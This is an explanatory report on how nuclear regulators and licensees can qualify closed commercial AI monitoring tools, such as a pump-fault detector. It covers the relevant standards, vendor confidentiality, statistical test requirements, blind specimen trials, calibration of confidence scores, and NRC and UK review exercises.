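The nuclear standard IEC 62671, from 2013, already offers a shorter way to assess commercial industrial digital devices of limited functionality. Such a device has one simple, well-defined main function, and users can adjust its settings but not reprogram it. ONR may accept an assessment against this standard instead of one against IEC 61508 if the licensee shows that it was equally broad and rigorous.

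Canada's CSA N290.14 covers the qualification of digital hardware and software for instrumentation and control in nuclear plants, and is not limited to simple devices. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety* gives guidance on bought-in smart devices. The agency's reports offer advice and don't replace a national regulator's requirements.

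The pump detector's function is not simple enough to justify the shorter route for devices of limited functionality, even though it has one stated purpose and the plant can change the alarm threshold but not the model. An engineer can check a pressure transmitter against a reference gauge over its whole range. There is no reference instrument for "healthy pump", and the detector's inputs can combine in far too many ways to check. A licensee that used IEC 62671 for the detector because customers can't reprogram it would be overlooking the part of the definition that requires a simple function. In Canada the detector might fit within N290.14, but the licensee would still need evidence about its training data.

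### Showing secrets to a regulator

A vendor can often show a regulator its files without making them public. In the United States, it marks the confidential passages and sends the NRC a public version of the document and a sworn statement explaining why those passages should stay secret. The NRC decides whether the reasons are good enough. Its staff can also read documents at the vendor's offices or on a secure website during an audit, but any information they use as the basis for a licensing decision must go into the formal record. In the United Kingdom, ONR is subject to freedom of information law, which has exemptions for trade secrets and for information whose release would harm commercial interests.

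The task force position requires the licensee to ensure that everyone who needs the information for the safety case can see it, including the licensee itself. Disclosure to the regulator alone is not enough, because the company responsible for the plant would then be relying on a judgement that it could not explain, or repeat when the product changed.

If a vendor doesn't want its customers to read its files, an independent assessor can read them under a confidentiality agreement. For the pump detector, the assessor could examine the training records at the vendor's offices and report the number of confirmed seal failures, the range of temperatures and any serious labelling errors. The licensee would not need to see another customer's pump records. The task force advises agreeing in advance how much detail the report will contain. If the report said only that the data are "adequate", the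 licensee and the regulator could not check that conclusion.

The best time to arrange access to this evidence is before the purchase, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract can give the licensee, its assessor and the regulator access, and require the vendor to keep the records for as long as the plant uses the product. It should also require the vendor to give notice of changes. If the training data belong to other companies, the vendor may need to get their permission or remove their names before sharing the data.

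### When the vendor refuses

Vendors often have ordinary commercial reasons for refusing to share evidence about how they built a product, so a refusal does not show that the product is bad. But the licensee still lacks that evidence, and neither a good reputation nor a long customer list replaces it.

In every safety class, ONR expects a licensee to make reasonable efforts to obtain source code and to justify going without it. In class 3, ONR may accept an instrument without the code if the licensee does more checks of other kinds, such as extra testing. In class 2, the licensee may need statistical testing, which means testing the instrument on a large random sample of realistic cases.

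The task force ranks three options for devices with a target of one failure in 100 demands. The best is for the licensee to get the code and analyse it. If it can't, it should show that it tried and that no simpler or already justified device is available, and then test the device statistically. The last option is to use different instruments together, make a weaker claim for each, and audit the manufacturers to help show that the instruments really are different. For a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, the task force expects analysis of the code and doesn't list these alternatives.

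For the pump detector, the search for an alternative may settle the matter quickly, because another vendor may be more open or the existing alarms and periodic tests may be good enough. If neither is true, adding a second detector is also a weak option when the vendor is secretive. Both products could use the same base model or public collection of pump failures, and would then tend to miss the same faults. Pearce described a similar problem with ordinary instruments, where products from different suppliers can share components and the software inside them.

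A licensee can also try to persuade a reluctant vendor to share evidence about how it built the product. It can pay for the vendor's time, let an independent assessor review the evidence instead of its own staff, or share an assessment with other plants. The prospect of more sales persuaded British instrument makers, but it may matter less to an AI vendor with few nuclear customers. Such a vendor also can't easily tell its nuclear customers about a weakness while keeping it from its other customers.

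Sometimes a plant needs an instrument before its assessment is finished. Pearce's examples are a failed instrument with no conventional replacement and a decommissioning job that needs protection only for a short time. In such cases, British engineers have argued for temporary use while the two-part assessment continues, by weighing the risk of using the instrument against the risk of not using it. The case for temporary use is weaker for the pump package, because the plant can keep its periodic test and use the detector only for early warning until the vendor agrees to open its files.

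## What testing from the outside can prove

A licensee can run test cases through the pump detector and count its mistakes without the vendor's help. This is why British regulators turn to statistical testing when a manufacturer keeps its source code secret. What such a test proves depends on how many cases there are and where they came from.

### How many tests a claim needs

Let p be the probability that the detector misses a fault when there is one to find. If the tests are independent, a detector with this miss rate catches n faults in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The licensee wants to rule out miss rates of p or worse, so it needs enough tests that a detector this bad would rarely pass them all. If "rarely" means with probability α or less, then:

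(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 percent confidence (α = 0.05) that the detector misses fewer than 1 fault in 100, the licensee needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to 299 tests without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the licensee needs 2,995. When p is small, 3/p is a good approximation of the number of tests needed.

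If the detector misses once, the licensee needs many more tests to support the same claim. The licensee must then add the chance that a bad detector misses exactly once to the chance that it never misses, so the condition becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss | Years to collect the no-miss number at three faults a year |
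|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 1 fault in 10 | 29 | 46 | About 10 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | About 100 |
| Misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 1,000 |

The rate of three confirmed pump faults a year is an assumption, but a plant with ten times as many would still need a decade to collect the recordings the second row requires. A server could replay thousands of recordings fairly quickly, but the plant doesn't have that many.

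The licensee also has to choose its plan before testing starts. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one miss, and decides to continue to 473. A detector that misses exactly 1 fault in 100 now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. If the vendor retrains the model to fix the miss, testing has to start again from zero.

Ninety-five percent confidence means that this procedure would pass a detector at the limit no more than one time in twenty, not that the detector has a 95 percent chance of being good. A vendor that keeps submitting new versions can therefore get a bad one through by luck. If ten versions each miss 1 fault in 10, the chance that at least one of them catches 29 out of 29 is about 38 percent. The reviewer should ask how many attempts came before the one in the report.

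False alarms are far easier to measure because healthy pumps constantly produce the data needed. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, three pump-years without a false alarm are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per pump per year. A plant that replays a year of recordings from ten similar healthy pumps could see up to four false alarms and still support that claim.

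Testing cannot practically demonstrate much higher reliability. Designers of life-critical systems have historically had to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours, and showing 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion missions without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the most critical software is often required to be more dependable than anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, but also notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

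The pump detector needs much less testing than that. If the licensee's safety case relies on it to catch nine faults in ten, 29 good tests would be enough, though the hard part is making sure they are good.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the test cases resemble real use, each one adds separate information, somebody knows the right answers, the vendor did not train on the same cases, and the product stays the same. With a closed AI component, a licensee can easily violate any of these conditions without noticing.

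Some of the best evidence comes from ultrasonic inspection. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) describes work for the NRC in which researchers trained a neural network to sort cross-section images of metal into "flaw" and "no flaw". They trained it on a steel plate with four saw cuts and tested it on a second plate with very similar cuts. It recognised 83 percent of the flaw images from the second plate and raised false alarms on 5 percent of the images without flaws. When they scanned the second plate with a probe that sends a different type of sound wave, the network recognised none of the flaw images. Even on the plate it had trained on, it recognised only 35 percent with the new probe.

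The second probe changed the operating profile, which is the range and frequency of inputs that a tool receives in real use. Less obvious changes can also alter this profile. When Sun and colleagues left out a step that cropped the images before they reached the network, detection on the second plate again fell to zero. A plant could have the same problem if its pump sensors filter signals differently from the sensors used for the test recordings.

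Test results also depend on the mix of faults. Suppose the detector always misses one type of fault that makes up 5 percent of all pump faults, and catches all the others. It would pass 29 randomly chosen tests about 23 percent of the time. If the plant depends on the detector for six types of fault, it needs 29 tests of each type, or 174 in all, to support a 90 percent claim for each. Simulation can supply that many tests, but only for faults that somebody thought to simulate. Villarreal and colleagues' networks got 27 out of 27 right on simulated malfunctions, which would be two tests short of a 90 percent claim. The detector could not detect the seventh malfunction they tried.

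Testers can easily overestimate how many independent tests they have. The 406 flaw images from the second steel plate all came from four saw cuts. The network recognised 54 percent of the images of one cut, which was inside the weld, and at least 91 percent of the images of each other cut. Results for images of the same cut tend to be correlated, so for a claim about new flaws the plate is closer to four tests than to 406. Likewise, readings taken once a second for an hour from one failing seal give 3,600 data points but count as only one test.

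Each test case also needs a known right answer. For a pump, that answer usually comes from a mechanic who opened it and wrote down what was wrong. If the maintenance record lists "seal replaced" because the schedule called for it, nobody knows whether the seal was failing. Including doubtful records can make the detector look better or worse than it is, but leaving them out may remove the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest.

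Overlap with the training data can greatly inflate a test score. Sun and colleagues trained another version of their network on three fatigue cracks in a section of pipe. It then recognised 92 percent of the images of four saw cuts in the same section. It recognised only 2 percent and 20 percent of those in the two plates, and none of the cracks in a different pipe. The network had apparently learned something specific to that section of pipe. Sun and colleagues suggest that developers not split data from one specimen between training and testing.

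A licensee that has never seen the vendor's training records cannot check for this directly. It can avoid the problem by testing with recordings it has never shared, or with recordings made after the vendor froze the model. The second approach requires a reliable date from the vendor, and it fails if the package sends plant data back for the next round of training. Public collections of pump failures are the riskiest test data.

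The final condition is that the tested version is the one in use. This is the easiest to check, using a digital fingerprint of the model file and its settings.

### Blind trials on flawed specimens

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with several of these problems for decades. Real cracks are rare in their work too, and an inspector who misses one may not find out for years. So the industry makes specimens with known flaws and tests inspectors on them.

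In the United States, Appendix VIII of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) inspection code requires inspectors, procedures and equipment all to show that they can reliably find and size flaws in samples that imitate real defective components. According to EPRI Journal, ASME published the appendix in 1989 and utilities had until 1997 to comply fully. The utilities chose EPRI to run a single programme for the whole industry.

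European practice adds a written argument, partly because no affordable set of test pieces could cover every size, position and type of flaw. Under the method of the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), the applicant submits a technical justification, which sets out the evidence that the inspection will find and size the flaws it is meant to. The method also includes trials on test pieces, which are called open if the inspectors know about the flaws beforehand and blind if they do not. An independent qualification body reviews everything and issues the certificates.

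ENIQ's *Qualification of NDT Systems that Make Use of ML* (2021) extends this to machine learning and describes the process as mostly similar to the one for traditional systems. ENIQ (2026) added this document to the recommended practices in its main methodology. US practice seems less settled. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a talk on "AI Qualification Protocol Development" at a January meeting with industry.

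Inspection engineers are familiar with the number 29 in the first row of the table. An inspector who finds only 90 percent of flaws would find 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent. A perfect score therefore shows a detection rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence. With 28 flaws the probability would be 5.2 percent, just above the 5 percent limit.

A perfect detection score proves little unless the trial also counts false calls. Sun and colleagues had one network that recognised every image of a flaw in a plate, but it also called 99 percent of the images of sound metal flawed. A network that called every image flawed would get the same detection score. A trial therefore needs plenty of sound metal and a limit on false calls that the organisers set in advance.

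At Ringhals in Sweden, the AI tool that screens scans of the reactor lid went through open and blind trials. The plant had no suitable specimens, so EPRI shipped specimens it had made for US plants, and the Swedish qualification body checked and approved them. The AI had to find every known flaw in the blind specimens before the human analysts could start their part. According to EPRI Journal, the AI found them all, and every analyst who took the test with it passed.

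The strength of this evidence depends heavily on the number of flaws, which the article does not give. Finding ten out of ten would show a detection rate of at least 74 percent with 95 percent confidence, and finding 40 out of 40 would show at least about 93 percent. The Swedish body did not have to rely on the count alone, because it also had a technical case and the analysts' results. Vattenfall's analysts also reviewed all the data by hand for several days before they trusted the tool. Most of this account comes from EPRI, which helped develop the tool.

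Specimens can't reproduce everything about real work. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, looked at two US plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, where inspections missed flaws that people could see clearly when they reviewed the recorded data later. Time pressure and tiredness are hard to recreate in a blind trial. An AI tool does not get tired, but it has a different weakness. In an evaluation of widely used software that analyses eddy-current scans of steam generator tubes, the NRC warned that using such software instead of human inspectors could make new forms of degradation harder to detect, and there are no specimens of those forms to test it on.

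For the pump detector, the equivalent of a flawed specimen would be a test rig with deliberately damaged pumps, or a library of recordings from failures that mechanics had confirmed. A single plant could hardly afford either, but utilities could share the cost through a body such as EPRI. The library would have to stay secret, and whoever ran it should record every vendor's attempts, because vendors would otherwise gradually learn the answers.

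### The tests of Box

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has tested a commercial AI tool in roughly the way a licensee would have to. The tool, Trueflaw's flaw finder Box, arrived already trained. Elen and colleagues gave it ultrasonic scans of mock-up welds between pipes and nozzles, most of them 12 to 14 inches across. Most of the mock-ups contained fatigue cracks, and a few contained machined notches. The team collected the scans by the same procedure the vendor had used for its training data, so the test measured Box's performance under the conditions it was built for.

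An inspector with the highest level of certification compared each of Box's indications with the known flaws. The first indication of a real flaw counted as a detection. Repeat indications of the same flaw and indications with no size counted as neither detections nor false calls. Anything else was a false call. One output file contained six indications for two flaws, of which two counted as detections, three were repeats and one had no size. If the repeats had counted as false calls, Box would have looked much worse. The position data were too limited for the team to set a fixed tolerance for how close an indication had to be to a flaw.

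The April 2025 version missed three flaws and had a detection rate of 92.5 percent, which implies that it found 37 of 40. Elen and colleagues put the 95 percent bounds at 81.5 and 99.2 percent, so the test does not establish that Box finds at least 90 percent of such flaws. With three misses, the test would have needed 76 flaws to support that claim. The team also scanned the welds from both sides. If the 40 included some flaws twice, once from each side, there were fewer independent tests and the bounds should be wider.

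Only 44 percent of the indications that counted were real flaws, which means about 47 false calls for the 37 detections. The team also reports a false call probability of 44 percent but doesn't make clear what it is a percentage of. The proportion of false calls would be higher in a plant, where most welds have no flaws and nearly every call would be false. That proportion may be acceptable for a tool that tells analysts where to look. In field trials of EPRI's tool for reactor lids, the AI flagged about 3 percent of the data on average, which still spared the analysts most of the tedious work.

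If the next version's perfect score again came from 40 independent tests, it would support a detection rate of at least 92.8 percent, enough for the 90 percent claim. However, both versions analysed the same scans, so a regulator would want to know whether the vendor learned which flaws the first version missed before building the second. If it did, the second test was not blind. False calls also rose, so some of the improvement may have come simply from flagging more.

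In *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen listed retraining the weld models as a next step, to find out whether plants need their own versions. If they do, a good laboratory score would be weaker evidence of how the models perform at any particular plant, and each retrained version would need its own trial.

### When the detector reports 87 percent

Adelard advises against relying on a figure such as 87 percent confidence in a seal fault, and the way a network calculates that figure is one reason to follow the advice. The network calculates a raw score for each possible answer, then uses a standard formula to make the scores positive and scale them to add up to 100 percent. The results look like probabilities even for a pump unlike any in the training data. Sun and colleagues note that a model will give some result for any input, and that methods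 for measuring its uncertainty are still being researched.

Even a well-made score can be badly wrong at the plant if faults are rarer there than in the training data. Suppose half of the vendor's training records showed a fault, and that in such a mixture, 87 percent of the records given a score of 87 percent have a fault. The odds of a fault at that score are then 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. If only one pump record in 100 shows a fault at the plant, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of even. Multiplying 6.7 by 1/99 gives odds of about 0.068 to 1, or a probability of about 6 percent. The maintenance engineer would open about sixteen pumps with that score for every fault found.

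A score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. The licensee can check this without access to the model. It collects past outputs, groups them by score, and has mechanics establish what was actually wrong with each pump. If the detector gave 100 alarms with an average score of 87 percent and mechanics found 52 faults, the score is far too high. To sum up the error over all groups, analysts often use the expected calibration error:

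Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

In this formula, n_b is the number of outputs in a group, N is the total number of outputs, a_b is the share of the group's outputs that were right, and c_b is the group's average score.

The check takes more data than one might expect. With only ten alarms in the group, a perfectly calibrated detector would be right seven times or fewer about 13 percent of the time, so seven out of ten would be no cause for concern. The check also covers mainly high scores. Plants open the pumps that alarm and leave the others running, so they learn almost nothing about whether low scores are right. To find out whether pumps given a 3 percent chance of a fault have faults 3 percent of the time, mechanics would have to inspect some pumps that the detector rates as healthy. Scheduled overhauls are a good opportunity to do this, provided that somebody records the scores beforehand.

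If the scores are consistently too high, the plant can make its own conversion table, in which a score of 87 might mean 52 percent. The table is valid only while the model and the mix of faults stay the same.

### Counting experience at other plants

A vendor with many customers may already have the test cases that one plant lacks. The same formula applies to those cases, but the relevant number is how many real faults the detector faced, and years in service are a poor substitute for that count.

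Suppose 100 plants have used the package for three years, and each has one seal failure a year. The vendor can truthfully report 300 plant-years of use with no recorded miss. If all 300 failures count as tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is below 1 percent. But if mechanics compared the seal with the detector's output in only one case out of five, there are 60 usable tests, and the limit rises to 4.9 percent. If only 20 of those involved the current version of the model, it rises to 14 percent.

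Those 20 cases also need to come from pumps that resemble the plant's own in type, duty and sensors. The vendor should supply every confirmed failure from the customers it counts, since a selection of successes has no statistical value. The evidence is stronger if the customers agreed to report before anyone knew the results. A regulator could ask plants that use such a package for early warning to record, at each overhaul, what the detector showed and what the mechanics found. After a few years, a group of plants might have enough cases to support the claim of nine in ten.

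For software that runs continuously, the IEC 61508 guidance on "proven in use" products counts hours instead of demands. Nearly 500,000 hours without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours with 99 percent confidence. Hours are a sensible measure for crashes and false alarms but a misleading one for missed faults, because a detector that watches a healthy pump for 500,000 hours has had no faults to miss.

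### Combining tests with other evidence

The calculations so far assume that the licensee knows nothing about the detector except its test results. The licensee usually knows more than that, and a method called conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without assuming anything the engineers are unwilling to state. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that people can rarely be certain of a reliability claim, and examines what follows when an expert states a level of confidence in one.

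Suppose engineers have studied the vendor's data and development records and are 90 percent confident that the detector misses no more than 1 fault in 100. In the worst case consistent with that judgment, there is a 90 percent chance that the miss rate is exactly 1 in 100 and a 10 percent chance that the detector misses every fault. The chance that it misses the next fault is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 11 percent.

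The detector now catches all 29 faults. A detector that misses many faults would be unlikely to do this, and one that misses every fault could not. When the engineers recalculate under the worst assumption still possible, the chance of missing the next fault falls to about 1.1 percent. If they had been only 50 percent confident at the start, it would be about 1.9 percent. These figures are overall chances of failure, so they cannot be compared directly with the 10 percent limit on the miss rate that 29 tests support by themselves. But a modest number of tests supports a much stronger conclusion when there is good evidence about how the vendor built the product.

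The result depends on where the 90 percent came from. For conventional software, engineers can base such a figure on experience with similar products and development methods. They have much less experience with trained models, and if the vendor doesn't share its files, they have almost nothing to base a figure on. The licensee then has only its 29 tests to rely on, and it may not be able to find that many.

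## What actual and mock reviews have asked for

The NRC was already dealing with trained monitoring models in the 1990s, when utilities wanted to calibrate their safety-related instruments less often. A reactor has redundant instruments for each important quantity, such as four sensors measuring the water level in one steam generator. Technical specifications required plants to calibrate all of them at every refuelling outage, although fewer than 5 percent needed correction, according to *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment*, which University of Tennessee researchers wrote for the NRC in 2006.

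EPRI and a group of utilities proposed that software should monitor the instruments while the plant ran. At each outage the plant would calibrate at least one of the redundant sensors, in rotation, plus any that the software had flagged. No sensor would go more than eight years without calibration. EPRI sent the NRC a detailed submission in 1998, and the NRC accepted the concept in July 2000. EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring Technical Specification Instruments* (2002) includes the NRC's full evaluation.

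### How the software notices a drifting sensor

On-line monitoring compares each reading with an estimate of what it should be. The difference is called the residual. Because nobody knows the true water level, the estimate has to come from other readings. EPRI described two ways to get it.

The simpler program averages the readings from the redundant sensors, leaving out any that disagree strongly with the rest. It cannot detect a fault that makes all the readings drift together, because the average drifts too.

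The other, the Multivariate State Estimation Technique (MSET), learns from records of normal operation. It compares simultaneous readings from many sensors with its training data and estimates what each sensor should show. It can use sensors that measure different things, so it may detect when all the level sensors drift at once.

MSET then has to decide whether a residual is noise or drift, for which it uses a sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the residuals of a healthy sensor scatter around zero with standard deviation σ, and engineers want to detect a shift of size M. After each residual rᵢ, the software adds this amount to a running total:

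(M / σ²) × (rᵢ − M/2)

The total tends to rise if the sensor has shifted and fall if it hasn't. The software reports drift when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss. If the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), the software accepts the sensor as healthy and starts again. With α and β both at 1 percent, the two limits are about 4.6 and −4.6. If the sensor has shifted by one standard deviation, the total rises by 0.5 per reading on average, so the software needs about ten readings to report the drift.

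Those error rates hold only if the estimate is sound and the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. If the plant runs in a way the training data did not cover, the estimate may be wrong and a healthy sensor can look faulty.

The technical review also covered neural networks that compress all the readings and rebuild them, much like the pump model that NRC staff built two decades later.

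### The NRC's conditions

NRC staff assessed only whether on-line monitoring was acceptable as a concept. They reviewed neither program and left the choice of algorithm and software to the user.

The reviewers judged the new method by comparing it with ordinary calibration. A licensee had to show that the new method was at least as good and as reliable. If it had inherent weaknesses, the licensee had to show that they would not significantly affect safety and that the advantages outweighed them. In an ordinary calibration, a technician feeds the instrument known inputs across its whole range, with accuracy traceable to national standards, and checks its physical condition. But plant staff learn little about the instrument's accuracy between outages.

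The staff identified three weaknesses in on-line monitoring. The estimate may be inaccurate, its accuracy is not traceable to a standard, and the software normally monitors the instrument at only one operating point. A pressure sensor that is accurate at full-power pressure can still be wrong at the lower pressure where it is supposed to trigger a reactor shutdown.

The staff set 14 requirements to deal with these and other concerns. A licensee applying for an amendment had to address each one or justify why it did not apply. For example, the software had to distinguish a real change in the plant from a drifting instrument, or the licensee had to compensate with procedures. Instruments that normally read at the top or bottom of their range were unsuitable unless the licensee could show otherwise. The licensee also had to include an allowance for monitoring at only one operating point, based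 on the instrument's calibration history or on EPRI's study of how similar instruments drift.

The first requirement, probably the hardest, was that the licensee put numerical bounds on every uncertainty in the estimate and account for them in the alarm limits or the plant's setpoint calculations. EPRI started with the drift that the setpoint calculation already allowed and reduced it. For example, a calculation might allow a drift of 1 percent of the instrument's range. If the estimate could be off by 0.3 percent and the single-point allowance is 0.2 percent, simple subtraction leaves a limit of 0.5 percent, at which the plant recalibrates.

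The technical review described two ways to find the uncertainty of the estimate. Analytical formulas give a margin with each prediction. Monte Carlo methods repeat the calculation many times with varied data, for example by retraining the model on random resamples of the training records, and measure how much the predictions change. Both depend on assumptions, including that the training data contain no errors and cover the plant's future operating range. Argonne was still working on the uncertainty analysis for MSET when EPRI published its guidance in December 2002, more than two years after the NRC had accepted the concept.

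### Commercial packages and their developers

The 2000 evaluation did not approve any commercial package. The NRC repeated in 2006 that it endorsed none of the methods and that a licensee would have to fully describe and justify its own method. It added that reviewers of an amendment would need to understand the method's technical details, so a licensee free to choose its software would still have to understand it.

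EPRI's project used SureSense, a commercial package from Expert Microsystems. EPRI described checks of the software by Argonne, the vendor and an independent EPRI review, and provided an acceptance test that a plant could repeat every quarter. It also thanked three Expert Microsystems employees, which suggests that the vendor was cooperative. *Summary of Meeting to Discuss the Staff’s Review of EPRI Topical Report* (Olshan, 2000) records that EPRI representatives spent two days in February 2000 discussing the draft evaluation with NRC staff and gave a presentation on MSET.

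A licensee with a package like this is in a better position than the buyer of the pump detector. The licensee trains the model on its own plant's records, so it has the training data even if the vendor keeps the code secret. It can also check a result by calibrating the sensor against a known standard. The pump detector came already trained on other companies' pumps, and the only way to check its result for a seal may be to open the pump.

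Even so, the concept was slow to reach plants. By about 2012, no US plant had received the licence amendment needed to use it, according to *Extending Sensor Calibration Intervals in Nuclear Power Plants*, although experience at Sizewell B in Britain had shown that sensors may stay within tolerance for eight years or longer. The paper still listed quantifying uncertainty as a key area for work. Because the NRC had left the algorithm to the user, each licensee also had to make the most difficult part of the case itself.

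A later applicant, Analysis and Measurement Services of Tennessee, supplied that part itself when it submitted its own monitoring method for pressure transmitters in July 2020. The NRC audited the supporting documents and sent formal questions, which the company answered in its *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2021). A vendor that applies in its own name has to be open with the regulator but may still withhold information from its customers.

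In July 2025, a group of plant owners sent the NRC a paper on instrument monitoring. The NRC received the full text, and Lynde (2025), in *Transmittal of “Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices”*, asked it to withhold the supplier's proprietary information from the public. The public version, Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025), describes how engineers trained a pattern-recognition model on four level sensors in one steam generator and then replayed a period when one of them drifted. The model's predictions remained accurate, so the drifting sensor stood out. A simple average was less useful, because the faulty reading moved towards the average and seemed to agree with it better.

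The public version leaves out the description of the software's fault detectors and much of the comparison between methods. Someone with only that version would know that the model caught one drifting sensor in a single test.

### The mock application of 2025

Dennis of the NRC has said that the 2000 evaluation and the technical review inform how the agency handles newer AI. To find out what a modern review might involve, the NRC worked on a mock application with two government laboratories, with Argonne as the applicant and Sandia National Laboratories as the reviewer. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the exercise.

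Argonne submitted PRO-AID, a program that diagnoses faults in a system for purifying liquid sodium, which some advanced reactors use as a coolant. The system is part of a test facility at Argonne. One of its components is a cold trap, which cools the sodium so that impurities come out of it. PRO-AID contains a physics-based model of the system, calibrated with training data. When the sensors disagree with the model, the program treats the pattern of disagreement as symptoms and ranks the possible faults by probability:

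P(fault | symptoms) ∝ P(symptoms | fault) × P(fault)

The last term is the prior probability, which is how likely the fault was before any symptoms appeared. Suppose a blocked trap has a prior of 2 percent and would produce the observed symptoms 90 percent of the time, while a bad temperature sensor has a prior of 6 percent and would produce them 10 percent of the time. The products are 0.018 and 0.006, so if these are the only candidates, there is a 75 percent chance that the trap is the cause. If bad sensors were actually four times as common as assumed, the sensor would be the more likely cause, so the reviewers had good reason to ask where the priors came from.

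Sandia's review had two steps. The first was to decide whether the application was ready for review, using a scale from *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* by Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), who designed it to help users decide how far to trust an AI system.

| | Level 1: not addressed | Level 2: basic | Level 3: systematic | Level 4: comprehensive |
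|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Low confidence, from a broad benchmark | Medium confidence, from tests on the specific task | High confidence, from tests with end users and a strong account of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Some consideration | Significant consideration, and users know the results | Continuous testing |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a rough idea of how it works | Users have a useful idea | Users have an accurate idea |
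| Safety and security | Unknown | Known weaknesses and basic safeguards | Measured weaknesses and broad safeguards | Confidentiality and high confidence in the system's integrity |
| Usability | None | Basic | Intuitive and well targeted | Intuitive and adapts to the user and task |

The pump detector would start at level 1 for transparency. Its sales sheet might get it to level 2 for performance, and the plant's own tests could raise that to level 3. It could still score well for usability if the screens were clear, so an average of the five scores would be misleading. The levels are loosely worded, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a vendor had given robustness "some" or "significant" consideration.

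In the second step, Sandia evaluated safety under the same five headings:

- **Performance:** how well the model does its task, including the quality of its data and the uncertainty of its predictions
- **Bias and robustness:** whether it could behave unexpectedly in service, for instance after retraining or when an assumption no longer holds
- **Transparency:** whether the model is correct
- **Safety and security:** whether someone could tamper with the model, its data or its configuration files
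- **Usability:** whether people could misread the output, or trust it too much, and make an unsafe decision

Vilim and colleagues listed twelve examples of the reviewers' follow-up questions. Three were about how Argonne had built and tested the program, and two were about how it responded to different inputs. The other seven were about its use in service, such as how staff would set the detection threshold and when they would recalibrate the model.

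The team concluded that developers should think about deployment while still developing the AI, and that reviewers should pay close attention to deployment. It suggested using the readiness scale as a checklist, since applicants prepare more thoroughly when they know the criteria beforehand. It warned that the best-performing model may not give the safest system. The accuracy required of a tool should depend on how its errors affect the safety of the whole system, but the team left determining that accuracy to future work.

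PRO-AID was a favourable case for a review because its developers were on the applicant's team and could answer whatever Sandia asked. The program is also based on physics, so a reviewer can follow much of how it reaches its results.

The team expected to publish its report in early 2026, but there is no sign that it has. In February, Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* described the work as still under way. The report was planned for NRC's series of research information letters, but it is not among the five listed in NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026).

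### Workshops with regulators and industry

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and regulators work through a possible use of a technology before anyone applies for permission. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, runs an international version called RegLab, whose first cycle dealt with AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants developed a use case from an initial problem statement, wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and the environment, and examined both in two workshops. The subject is close to the pump package, but because the participants wrote the case themselves, the exercise is better evidence of what regulators want to discuss than of what a vendor would reveal.

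Britain has run two sandboxes on AI. The first, in 2023, covered two ideas licensees had proposed, and Adelard wrote the mock cases. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* presents the findings as input to future regulation, not as formal positions.

One idea was to use AI to help find defects in plant structures. The group distinguished between an adviser, which recommends things to inspect, and a supervisor, which can also decide that something needs no inspection. Normal inspections may still find a defect that the adviser misses, but they won't find one in something the supervisor has exempted from inspection.

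The other idea was an AI-controlled robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container. The group concluded that nobody could put a number on the AI's reliability at present. Where a failure could have serious consequences, it advised assuming that the AI will fail, which means setting its probability of failure to 1. For the glovebox, the main change would be a stronger container that could withstand any blow from the robot's arm. An engineer can calculate the force of that blow without knowing anything about the AI, so a licensee could show that the container is strong enough even if the AI is a closed product.

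The group expected trouble getting access to AI code and suggested that treating the AI as a black box may be prudent. It thought operating experience could support lower reliability claims for robots with many hours of industrial use. It also advised assuming that existing training data are inadequate when an AI model moves to a new phase of operation, unless someone shows otherwise. This is probably the most important finding for off-the-shelf models, because every plant that buys one moves it to a new setting.

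The second sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026, went into more detail. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of AI: reading X-ray images of welds, and sorting or measuring nuclear waste. For each, the participants discussed whether the requirements were clear enough, whether the system met them at the start, and whether it would continue to meet them.

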